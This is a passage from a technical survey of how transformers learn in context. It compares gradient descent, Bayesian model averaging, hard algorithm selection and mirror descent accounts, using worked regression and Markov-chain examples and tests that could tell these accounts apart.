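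*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) removed much of the apparent conflict by proving that GD++ is itself a second-order method, because its repeated changes to the inputs in effect approximate an inverse. The number of steps it needs grows only as log log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, which is the rate associated with Newton's method. Whether to call it gradient descent or Newton's method is therefore partly a matter of naming, but the networks do use the curvature of the current prompt, which plain gradient descent does not.

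Further work has extended the family of algorithms:

- Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different noise levels. The networks learned a rule more accurate than GD++, with a form of momentum (carrying over part of earlier steps) and a rescaling of the answers that depends on their total size.
- Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, studied linear transformers whose layers share the same weights. With two layers and two input dimensions, the best preconditioner rotates the gradient as well as rescaling it once the prompt has at least 15 examples.
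- Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, constructed transformers that approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of quantities.

Each addition makes the account more flexible and harder to refute, since almost any network whose predictions improve from layer to layer will resemble some optimizer. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that at every layer of every linear transformer, whatever its weights, the prediction for the new input has the form w·x for some w computed from the examples. Evidence that such a network has learned to optimize must therefore come from whether a specific algorithm predicts how w changes between layers. Finding a small linear model inside the network is no evidence, because every linear transformer contains one.

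### The context as a change to the weights

A newer line of work aims to cover real transformers, without restricting attention to the linear kind. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a context is equivalent to a change in the weights of the feed-forward step. Let a be the output of attention without the context and a_C its output with the context. The feed-forward step begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change ΔW such that

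(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), exactly the missing difference. The formula works whenever a is not zero. (Connections that carry the input past a step require a further correction to the feed-forward step's bias.) Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of such changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient steps.

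Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position and layer in a more realistic architecture and checked the formula on regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the designs used in language models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They removed the prompt, changed Gemma 3's weights as the formula requires, and got nearly the same output probabilities as with the prompt.

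These identities are correct, but they don't show that a network learns by gradient descent. With ordinary numbers, the basic identity is just 2 × 4 = 8 × 1. If the context changes the input from 1 to 4, changing the multiplier from 2 to 8 instead would have the same effect. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen series of losses.

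The Gemma experiment shows that the identity does not require examples in the prompt. One of its prompts simply asked for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. The method first runs the model with the full context and records its activations, then solves for weight changes that reproduce them, and it must repeat this for every new token. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of changes would give the same output, and that in theory changes to the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. The calculation takes the result of attention as given, so it cannot explain how attention extracted the task from the prompt.

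Dherin and colleagues provide more informative evidence by testing properties of the weight changes that the algebra does not guarantee. In a transformer trained on regression, they compared the implicit changes with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. As the prompt grew, the implicit changes settled down in a transformer but not in a recurrent network, although the identity holds for both. These findings are therefore some evidence about learning, but because they come from regression, they support the claim about regression training but not the one about language models.

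The implicit changes also depend on the token being processed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that is used for every input. In a one-layer regression network, Dherin and colleagues approximated these separate changes with a single change fitted to up to 100 different queries. They conclude that for general transformers, no single fixed change exactly reproduces the effect of the context.

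### From regression to language models

The regression experiments differ from language models in several ways, and further experiments have narrowed some of these differences. Text doesn't put each question and its answer in the same position, so Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts with x and y at alternating positions. The first layer appeared to copy neighbouring entries into one position, and the network's overall error matched that of one gradient step, which is consistent with only the second layer doing the learning. Text isn't linear either, but a feed-forward step can turn inputs into features, and attention can then perform linear regression on those features. A network built this way learned to fit sine waves. Networks with softmax attention and the usual normalization still resembled the gradient descent construction, though less closely than linear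 ones did.

The remaining difference between these networks and language models is their training. The networks all trained on regression problems, where good predictions require estimating a w that changes with every prompt. A language model trains on text, and nobody has specified which small model it would fit to a prompt of translations, or which loss it would reduce. Vladymyrov and colleagues call the exact mechanism in large language models "still a major open problem". Fu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether in-context learning in language models behaves like fine-tuning by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues concluded that it does, and Shen and colleagues argued that it does not, partly because the order of the examples affects the two differently.

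Treating the strongest claim as settled can distort comparisons between architectures. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* represents transformers by an error-minimizing method that ignores correlations in the noise. Its synthetic test of optimality uses a single linear attention layer as the transformer. A proof that a state space model outperforms the error-minimizing method doesn't show that the model outperforms transformers in general, because a transformer that can run gradient descent isn't limited to it.

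## Choosing among learned algorithms

Suppose a network holds K learning procedures, as the algorithm selection account proposes, and procedure k turns the examples c and a new input x into a prediction Aₖ(c, x). One formula covers both selection and averaging:

prediction = Σ vₖ(c) × Aₖ(c, x), with the sum running over all K procedures

The weights vₖ(c) depend on the examples, are never negative and sum to 1. Under hard selection, one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Under Bayesian model averaging, vₖ(c) is the posterior probability of the class of tasks for which procedure k is optimal. Other rules are possible, and trained networks seem to use some of them.

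### Validating or testing

Linear regression with an unknown noise level is a simple case in which one procedure isn't enough, because the best ridge penalty, λ = σ²/τ², depends on the noise. Bai and colleagues used 20 coefficients, each with variance 1/20, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The best penalty is 0.2 for the less noisy prompts and 5 for the noisier ones.

They constructed transformers that choose in two ways. In the first, post-ICL validation (ICL stands for in-context learning), the transformer splits the examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs every procedure on the training part and keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation part.

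The earlier prompt has the pairs (1, 1.8) and (2, 3.9) and the new input 3. Suppose w has prior variance 1 and the noise variance is either 0.01 or 1, with equal prior weight, so the two ridge penalties are also 0.01 and 1. Using only the first pair, ridge regression estimates w as 1.78 with the small penalty and 0.90 with the large one. The squared errors on the second pair are 0.11 and 4.41, so validation selects the small penalty. Exact Bayesian averaging uses both pairs to estimate w and the noise level, and gives posterior weight 0.77 to the noise variance of 0.01 and 0.23 to the noise variance of 1.

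| Method | Prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|
| Validation, with w fitted to the first pair | 5.35 |
| Hard selection by posterior weight, with w fitted to both pairs | 5.75 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 5.53 |

Validation loses accuracy because it holds back data, and both forms of selection ignore the less likely noise level.

The other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, computes a simple statistic of the prompt and uses it to choose a procedure. In Bai and colleagues' example, a single attention layer can check whether every y is 0 or 1. If every y is, the transformer runs logistic regression, and otherwise it runs least squares. This works only when a simple statistic separates the cases.

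For prompts with K possible noise levels, the exact Bayesian predictor is a mixture of K ridge regressions, whose weights depend on the examples in a complicated way. Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer using validation can come close to this predictor. With N examples, the transformer's expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3). The same bound, up to a constant, applies to the average squared distance between its predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. With enough examples, a network that selects gives nearly the same outputs as one that averages, though halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. The construction can also blend all the fits whose validation error is within a small margin of the lowest, so it isn't strictly hard selection.

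These proofs show what a transformer can do, but the evidence on trained transformers is less specific. Bai and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on mixed noise levels. After 20 examples, its error was close to the lowest possible at both test levels, and it beat ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained at one noise level did well at that level but worse at the other. A transformer trained on both regression and classification performed nearly as well as the best standard method on each task. Bai and colleagues conclude that such a network must be selecting algorithms "to some extent". But they measured only its errors, and a Bayesian average over noise levels would produce similar errors.

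### The selective induction head

More specific evidence comes from a task that let researchers compare a trained network's attention with a known algorithm. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a variant that first has to work out where to copy from. In the task's sequences, each token depends only on the token k places earlier. The lag k is drawn at random for each sequence, for example from 1, 2 and 3. The probability P(a → b) that token a leads to token b is the same in all sequences, so the network can store these probabilities in its weights and only has to infer the lag.

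They constructed a transformer that does this in three attention layers:

1. At each position i, the first layer scores every lag by how well it accounts for the token there. The score is sᵢ,ₖ = P(xᵢ₋ₖ → xᵢ) / Σ P(xᵢ₋ₗ → xᵢ), with the sum running over all possible lags l. The softmax in attention does the division.
2. The second layer collects the scores from the whole sequence and averages them for each lag.
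3. The third layer turns the averages into weights through another softmax and copies the tokens at the various lags in proportion to these weights. The output step then looks up which tokens are likely to follow.

With equal prior weights and n observed transitions, the formulas for the weights are:

| Method | Weight of lag k, before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | exp( Σ log P(xᵢ₋ₖ → xᵢ) ) |
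| Selective induction head | exp( β × (1/n) × Σ sᵢ,ₖ ) |

The constant β, fixed in training, controls how strongly the head favours the lag with the highest average. D'Angelo and colleagues note that their predictor resembles Bayesian model averaging but combines the evidence differently.

One difference is that the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, while a score is always between 0 and 1. Suppose lag 1 gives nine of ten transitions a probability of 0.6 and the tenth only 0.001, while lag 2 gives all ten a probability of 0.4. Bayes' rule puts 91% of the weight on lag 2, because lag 1 made the tenth transition so improbable. The head's average scores are 0.54 for lag 1 and 0.46 for lag 2. With β = 100, the value D'Angelo and colleagues used in their construction, the head puts more than 99.9% of the weight on lag 1.

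The head also averages evidence over the sequence, whereas Bayes' rule sums it. Bayesian weights become more concentrated as a sequence grows, but the head gives the same weights after ten transitions as after a thousand if the average scores are the same. A large β concentrates the head's weights even when there is little evidence, and a small β keeps them spread out however much there is. This difference matters because the proof of the mixture guarantee requires weights that follow Bayes' rule.

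In long sequences, the head still selects the true lag if that lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues proved this for two lags and a few other special cases, and relied on simulations for the rest.

In the trained transformers, attention in the first and third layers was nearly identical to that in the construction, and the third layer put almost all its weight on one lag, as with a large β. Their accuracy matched that of a method that picks the single most likely lag. Transformers with only two layers could not solve the task. This is good evidence for hard selection as a mechanism, but it comes from one small task and from comparing attention patterns, without changing them to see how the predictions respond. With only two possible lags and short sequences, however, the trained networks seemed closer to Bayesian averaging than to picking the most likely lag.

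The formula for the head's weights can also be derived from mirror descent. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) changed the task so that a new lag is drawn at random for every token. The network must infer the probabilities of the lags, which differ between sequences. Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent for quantities that must stay positive and sum to one. It multiplies each quantity by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales. If all lags start out equally probable, the gradient for lag k is proportional to the sum of the scores sᵢ,ₖ, so one step of mirror descent gives exactly the weights of the selective induction head. They proved that the result is a first-order approximation to the exact Bayesian predictor, and found that three-layer transformers learn something close to it. The same formula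 can therefore describe selection, an optimization step or approximate averaging, depending on the task and the value of β.

### Selection as the limit of averaging

When one hypothesis holds nearly all the posterior weight, averaging and hard selection give the same answer, so hard selection by posterior weight is a limiting case of Bayesian averaging. Selection by another score, such as validation error or the head's average, is a separate explanation, even if it eventually chooses the same hypothesis. Outputs alone can distinguish averaging from hard selection only on prompts where the evidence is still weak.

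*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* describes such a test. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a function on 16 symbols. Half of the functions are arbitrary one-to-one maps. The others are involutions, which pair up the symbols and swap the two in each pair. If an involution sends 3 to 9, it must send 9 to 3, whereas an arbitrary map could send 9 to any unused symbol. The probability that a network gives to 3 as the output for 9 therefore shows how much weight it puts on involutions.

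After two unrelated examples, the exact posterior weight of the involutions is 0.55, but a hard selector would treat it as 1. The weights implied by the trained transformer's outputs differed from the exact weights by 0.004 or less on average, which rules out hard selection as a description of its outputs on this task.

Another of the paper's experiments found neither selection nor averaging. It replaced the involutions with rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places. The symbols' meanings changed from prompt to prompt, and each prompt included a key to their order. An exact Bayesian predictor would give rotations a weight of 0.995 after three consistent examples, but the transformers treated every function as arbitrary, even with 316 million parameters. They succeeded when the symbols' meanings stayed fixed. A network can weigh two classes of hypothesis only if it has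 learned to compute the evidence that distinguishes them.

Feder and Urbanke tested averaging over three families of artificial sources, without telling the network which family had produced a sequence. After four tokens, the log loss of their four-layer transformers was only 0.0025 to 0.0052 bits higher than that of the exact mixture. This fits averaging, but it is weaker evidence than the involution test, because if the families predict similarly after so few tokens, hard selection would do almost as well.

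Averaging can also look like a deliberate preference for simple explanations. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Markov chains of order 1, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, and order 3, where it depends on the last three. An order-3 rule can always fit an order-1 sequence at least as well as an order-1 rule can, because its probabilities can ignore the two older symbols. Yet on new order-1 sequences, the transformer predicted from how often each symbol had followed the current one, while on order-3 sequences it used how often each symbol had followed the last three.

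The reason lies in the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a whole class of hypotheses gives to the context. For V symbols and a sequence of length T, it is approximately

log P(c | order s) ≈ best fit − ½ × Vˢ × (V − 1) × log T

The first term is the log-probability of the context under the best-fitting chain of order s. The second is a penalty for the number of probabilities to be estimated. A class with more free parameters spreads its probability over more possible sequences, so each gets less. With two symbols, 300 tokens and equal prior weights, the data favour order 1 over order 3 by a factor of 300³, or 27 million, if both fit about equally well. If the source has order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so the data eventually favour order 3.

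Deora and colleagues found the same preference in regression, where either all d coefficients or only the first d/2 could be non-zero. With more than d/2 but fewer than d examples, both kinds of solution could fit the examples perfectly, but the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the simpler one.

The preference depended on the training mixture. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to the simpler statistics when it saw an order-1 sequence. The Bayesian account predicts this, since order 1 then has no prior weight as a separate class. The result is also evidence against a general preference for simplicity built into transformers.

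Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with strings of bits and their labels. When the examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", GPT-4 tended to follow the simpler copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. But nobody knows GPT-4's prior, so it may have copied the first bit because its prior gave that rule more weight, rather than because of a penalty on complexity.

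### Prompts outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs. Half of the functions used all 20 inputs (dense functions) and half used only two (sparse functions). The transformer did about as well on each kind as transformers trained only on that kind, so having to identify the kind barely reduced its accuracy.

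They then tested the network on functions that used other numbers of inputs. With about four inputs, its predictions after 16 examples lay between those of the two specialists, so it was neither simply selecting one of them nor doing exact Bayesian averaging. The data contained no noise, and no function of two inputs can perfectly fit 16 examples from a function of four, so exact averaging would give the sparse class no weight and predict like the dense specialist. The network seems to have given both classes some weight, on prompts that its training loss did not cover.

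A transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves failed more badly. It predicted well on either kind alone, but when Yadlowsky and colleagues added a line and a wave together, its predictions became erratic unless one dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range. These failures show that the transformer could not combine the kinds of function it had learned into a new one, but they don't count against Bayesian averaging, which also predicts poorly when none of its hypotheses fits the data.

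### Choices fixed in training

"Algorithm selection" can also mean that training settles on one algorithm, which the network then applies to every prompt. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of choice. In its sequences, a special trigger token appears twice, and the network must predict that the token after the first trigger will also follow the second. An induction head can find the answer by locating the earlier trigger. But in each training sequence, the run of filler tokens before the first trigger is as long as the run before the second. A network can therefore also calculate the answer's position from the length of the sequence alone.

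Both algorithms are perfect on the training data, so the training loss alone doesn't favour either. The positional shortcut fails once the two stretches of filler differ in length. Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how varied the lengths in training are, which they measure by

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler of length ℓ. If all sequences have the same length, R is 1. If the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, R is about 0.14. The network learns the induction head when R is below a threshold, and fails on some new sequences when R is above a second, slightly higher threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, so more triggers require more varied lengths. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large training step on each of its two weight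 matrices, but Kawata and colleagues saw a similar transition with ordinary training.

Whether a network ends up closer to the memorizing or the generalizing predictor similarly depends on its training data. An experiment can show that the context determines the algorithm only if the algorithm changes with the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Deora and colleagues found this in a transformer that used order-1 statistics for some sequences and order-3 statistics for others with the same weights. Its training data still limited which statistics it used, and it continued to use order-3 statistics when given order-4 sequences.

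## Where the accounts agree and where their predictions differ

Bayesian model averaging, hard selection and gradient descent can all make exactly the same predictions. They do so in the most widely studied test problem, linear regression with normally distributed coefficients and noise. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the examples:

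exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²) × exp(−Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Taking minus the logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² gives, up to a constant,

J(w) = Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ²

Ridge regression minimizes J, so the ridge estimate is the most probable w, which hard selection would use. Because J is quadratic, the posterior is a normal distribution, whose mean lies at its peak. Averaging over all values of w therefore gives the ridge prediction too. Gradient descent on J also gives this prediction, because J has only one minimum and small enough steps always converge to it.

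The earlier prompt has the pairs (1, 1.8) and (2, 3.9) and the new input 3. If both variances are 1, the ridge estimate is 9.6/6 = 1.6 and the prediction is 4.8. Gradient descent on J/2 with a step size of 0.1 predicts 2.88, 4.03 and 4.49 after its first three steps, and approaches 4.8 with more steps. A network that outputs 4.8 could be using any of these methods.

The agreement extends to prompts with fewer examples than coefficients. Without noise, many values of w then fit the examples perfectly. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained network made predictions like those of the w with the smallest ‖w‖. Bayesian averaging with a normal prior approaches the same predictions as the noise shrinks to zero. Gradient descent that starts at zero also converges to this w, because each step adds only multiples of the inputs in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues compared methods by the distance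 between their predictions and the distance between the values of w implied by those predictions. Both measures use only outputs, so neither could distinguish the accounts in this setting.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, interprets the penalty, λ, as a measure of trust in the examples. Noisier examples increase λ, which pulls the estimate towards zero, while a wider prior gives the examples more influence. A network that has learned the right λ has therefore learned how much weight to give its prompt, whichever mechanism it uses.

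*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar equivalence between two ways of adapting to context. The first computes new parameters from the context, and the second keeps its parameters and routes inputs through different components. With squared loss, fixed features and a linear final step, both amount to ridge regression on combined features of the input and the context.

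*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis from earlier work that combines the gradient descent and Bayesian accounts. Under this hypothesis, small transformers use gradient descent to approximate Bayesian inference, and larger ones approximate it more closely because they can perform more steps.

The accounts agree only on point predictions. Suppose the prior variance of the weight w and the noise variance are both 1, and the prompt contains a single pair with x = 1. The posterior variance of w is then 0.5, so for a new input of 1, Bayesian averaging predicts y with a variance of 1.5. Hard selection treats w as known and predicts the same mean with a variance of 1. This overconfidence raises its average log loss by 0.047. The difference could show up in a language model's output probabilities, but not in the single number output by a network trained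 on squared error.

### A prior with two values

The accounts come apart when the prior is not normal. Suppose w is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Every input is x = 1 and the noise variance is 1, so each observation y is simply w plus noise. The probability of y under w = +1, divided by its probability under w = −1, is

exp(−(y − 1)²/2) / exp(−(y + 1)²/2) = exp(2y)

After several observations with sum S, the ratio is exp(2S). The posterior weight of +1 is then 1/(1 + exp(−2S)), and the weighted average of the two values is tanh(S), the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1.

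| Method | One observation, y = 0.5 | Four observations with mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Hard selection | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression with a standard normal prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one observation, least squares is almost indistinguishable from averaging, with an expected squared error only 0.001 higher, while the error of hard selection is 0.29 higher. After four observations the order is reversed, with hard selection adding 0.001 and least squares 0.22. An experimenter therefore needs to test both prompt lengths to tell averaging from the other two methods.

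Ridge regression does badly here even though its prior has the right mean and variance. It is the best of the methods that predict a fixed multiple of the observations' sum at each prompt length, but none of these methods can level off as tanh does. If the four observations have a mean of 2 instead of 0.5, least squares predicts 2 and ridge regression predicts 1.6. Averaging predicts 1.00, because no hypothesis gives a value above 1.

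Doubling all the observations while keeping the inputs the same tests for a whole family of algorithms. If a linear model's weights w start at zero, gradient descent on squared error will double its predictions, and so will iterative Newton's method. The number of steps, their sizes and any preconditioner make no difference, as long as they don't depend on the observations. A network whose predictions level off near 1 as the observations grow is using none of these algorithms, although it could still be taking gradient steps on some other small model.

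### One gradient step and the length of the prompt

Prompt length also separates a single gradient step from ridge regression, even under a normal prior. Take the summed loss ½ Σ (w − yᵢ)², again with every input equal to 1. One step from w = 0 gives η × n × ȳ, where n is the number of observations and ȳ their mean. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives ȳ × n/(n + 1). The two agree only if η = 1/(n + 1), so a fixed step size can match ridge regression at only one prompt length. For η = 0.2 that length is four:

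| Observations, all with mean 0.5 | Ridge regression | One gradient step, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If the loss is divided by n, one gradient step predicts η × ȳ at every length, while the ridge prediction moves towards ȳ as the number of observations grows. With η = 0.8, the two still agree only at four observations.

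A network trained and tested on prompts of one length could appear to have learned ridge regression when it had learned a single gradient descent step tuned to that length. Testing it at other lengths would expose the difference. However, this test would not rule out gradient descent in a network that computes its step size from the number of examples, or in one that takes enough steps on the penalized loss to converge.

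### Bayes' rule as an optimization step

For the two-valued prior, a different kind of optimizer gives exactly the Bayesian answer. Instead of adjusting w, it adjusts the weights on the two hypotheses. After each observation y, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis h by a factor that depends on its log loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × exp(−η × log loss of h)

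With η = 1, the factor is P(y | h), and the update is Bayes' rule.

For y = 0.5, the log losses of +1 and −1 are 0.125 and 1.125, leaving out a shared constant. The factors are 0.88 and 0.32, which rescale to weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The weighted average is 0.46, as before.

The same update is a step of mirror descent on the weights. Let vₕ be the weight of h. The loss to reduce is the weighted average of the hypotheses' log losses,

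Σ vₕ × (−log P(y | h))

The gradient with respect to vₕ, the weight on hypothesis h, is the log loss of h, so a mirror descent step multiplies vₕ by exp(−η × log loss of h). When η = 1, this factor is the probability that h gave the observation, so Bayesian updating is an optimization algorithm that takes one step of size 1 for each observation. The claim that a network "optimizes" can therefore conflict with the claim that it averages only if the first claim also specifies the loss and the quantities that the network adjusts.

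A smaller step size η keeps the weights closer to the prior, while a very large one amounts to hard selection. In the two-valued problem, the weighted average is tanh(η × S). For a single observation of 0.5, this gives 0.24 for η = 0.5, 0.46 for η = 1, 0.76 for η = 2 and 0.9999 for η = 10. A network could therefore have the general form of a Bayesian mixture and still be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

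The choice of loss matters as much as the step size. The log loss of a prediction that mixes hypotheses with weights vₕ is −log Σₕ vₕ P(y | h), which differs from the average of the hypotheses' separate losses. Its gradient involves the ratio P(y | h) / Σₖ vₖ P(y | k) instead of log P(y | h), so a mirror descent step on this loss only approximates Bayes' rule.

### Mirror descent on mixture weights

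D'Angelo and Flammarion studied a step of that second kind in transformers, using their task in which each token's lag is drawn at random. Let λ₁ to λₘ be the probabilities of the m possible lags, which the network must infer for each sequence. These λs are unrelated to the ridge penalty. Before any tokens appear, all combinations of probabilities are equally likely.

After N observed transitions, the exact Bayesian estimate is

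λₖ = (1 + expected number of transitions that used lag k) / (m + N)

The expectation in the formula runs over every possible assignment of lags to transitions, and there are mᴺ of these, so D'Angelo and Flammarion had to approximate it by random sampling. A single step of mirror descent takes far less computation. It starts with λₖ = 1/m for every lag and multiplies each λₖ by exp(η × Gₖ), where Gₖ is the gradient of the log-probability of the sequence with respect to λₖ. It then rescales the results to sum to one.

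To compare the step with the exact estimate, they approximated both for the case in which the sequence carries little evidence and all the Gₖ are nearly equal. Writing Ḡ for the average gradient, they found:

| Estimate | Value of λₖ when evidence is weak |
|---|---|
| One mirror descent step | 1/m + η × (Gₖ − Ḡ) / m |
| Bayesian posterior mean | 1/m + (Gₖ − Ḡ) / (m(m + 1)) |

The two expressions are equal when η = 1/(m + 1). In this sense, the step is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian predictor.

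Suppose there are two lags, and a transition has probability 0.6 under lag 1 and 0.2 under lag 2. The exact estimate of λ₁ is (1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5833, while a gradient step with η = 1/3 gives 0.5826. After 20 such transitions, the exact estimate is 0.93, but a step with the same η gives 0.999. The approximation becomes less accurate because the gradient grows with the length of the sequence. The transformer that D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed partly compensates by averaging the evidence over the sequence instead of summing it, so the effective step size shrinks as the sequence grows.

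The λs are unknown quantities in the source, and each possible combination of them is a hypothesis, so they are not posterior weights on rival hypotheses. If the rivals were "every token uses lag 1" and "every token uses lag 2", the first would have a posterior weight of 0.75 after one of these transitions, compared with an estimated λ₁ of 0.58. In a long sequence that uses both lags equally often, the estimates should settle near one half, however much evidence accumulates. Averaging the evidence suits such a task, but a mixture over fixed hypotheses has to sum the evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that transformers update the weights of competing hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

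D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer transformers on this task, with an alphabet of five symbols, three to five lags and sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. Some networks had a simplified architecture without feed-forward steps, and others used standard attention. Both types predicted about as accurately as the constructed transformer and the one-step method. All of these were close to the Bayesian predictor on short sequences but less accurate than it on longer ones. The trained networks' attention patterns also resembled those of the constructed transformer, and the first layer of the simplified network had learned the transition probabilities between symbols.

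The match is good evidence that the networks learned something close to the one-step method, but the experiment made such a match easier to find. D'Angelo and Flammarion tuned the method's step size separately for each sequence length. They also trained the networks only on the last token of each sequence, not on every position as language models are trained, because training on every position would require a compromise between the step sizes that suit different lengths.

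With five layers, the trained network did about as well as two mirror descent steps, and occasionally better on long sequences. D'Angelo and Flammarion present this as a comparison of accuracy and don't claim that the network performs two mirror descent steps.

More steps of mirror descent do not always bring the estimate closer to the Bayesian answer. A few extra steps help on long sequences, but at convergence mirror descent reaches the λs that make the sequence most probable. In the example with 20 transitions, it converges to λ₁ = 1, whereas the Bayesian estimate is 0.93. Stopping early keeps the estimate closer to its starting point, much as a penalty would. The idea that deeper networks are more Bayesian because they take more steps therefore holds only if the loss has its minimum at the Bayesian answer, as J does in ridge regression.

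### Tests that separate the accounts

When the prior is skewed, the accounts make different predictions after a single observation. Suppose w = +1 has prior weight 0.9, w = −1 has prior weight 0.1, and the observation is −0.5. The odds in favour of +1 fall from 9 to 3.3, so Bayesian averaging predicts 0.54 and hard selection by posterior weight predicts 1. Selection by fit alone, which ignores the prior, predicts −1. Least squares predicts −0.5.

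The clearest test of hard selection is a prompt that fits two hypotheses equally well. Zhao notes that the best predictor spreads its prediction across task families until the prompt makes one of them clear. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* works out the exact probabilities for the choice between rotations and arbitrary one-to-one maps on 16 symbols. The first example has a probability of 1/16 under both classes, so with equal priors each class keeps a weight of 0.5. For the next input, the mixture gives the output implied by the rotation a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/15 = 0.53. A hard selector would give it 1 or 1/15, depending on which class it chose.

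In the same task, a second example that fits the rotation raises the weight of the rotation class to 0.94. If a third example also fits but a fourth doesn't, the weight falls to exactly zero, and the mixture gives each of the 12 unused outputs a probability of 1/12. A method that averages bounded scores over the prompt, as the selective induction head does, would respond much less to the fourth example.

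For a regression version, suppose w is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the noise variance is 0.01. Nine of the ten inputs are 0, so those pairs provide no information about w. The tenth pair is (1, 0.9), which makes it almost certain that w is +1, so Bayesian averaging predicts 1.00 for a new input of 1. A gradient step of size 1 on the average loss predicts only 0.09, because averaging over all ten pairs divides the tenth pair's contribution by ten.

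Reordering the examples distinguishes methods that use them all at once from methods that process them in sequence. Order doesn't affect the Bayesian weights if every hypothesis treats the examples as independent, since a product has the same value in any order. It doesn't affect gradient descent on the summed loss either, but it does affect gradient descent on one example at a time. With x = 1 and a step size of 0.5, observing 1 and then 0 gives w = 0.25, while observing 0 and then 1 gives w = 0.5. Order can also affect validation by changing which examples are held back. In the earlier two-example prompt with an unknown noise level, fitting w to the second pair instead of the first changes the prediction from 5.35 to 5.84.

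Testing a network on a task outside the prior shows whether it is limited to the hypotheses it trained on. If the true w is 3, the least-squares estimate converges to 3 as the prompt gets longer, while the estimate from the mixture over +1 and −1 cannot exceed 1.

The table gives predictions for a new input of 1. Unless otherwise noted, the two values of w are equally likely and the noise variance is 1.

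| Test | Bayesian model averaging | Gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence | Hard selection by posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete prior: four observations with mean 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Skewed prior: weight 0.9 on +1, one observation of −0.5 | 0.54 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Tied hypotheses: observations that sum to zero | 0 | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| Reordered examples | No change | No change | No change |
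| Task outside the prior: w = 3, long prompt | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rare but decisive observation: one informative pair in ten, noise variance 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the skewed prior clearly distinguishes all three methods with one prompt. Reordering the examples doesn't distinguish between them, though it can rule out gradient descent on one example at a time. Akyürek and colleagues constructed an exact update that also uses one example at a time but reaches the ridge solution in any order, so reordering does not rule out every sequential method.

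### Versions that a test cannot refute

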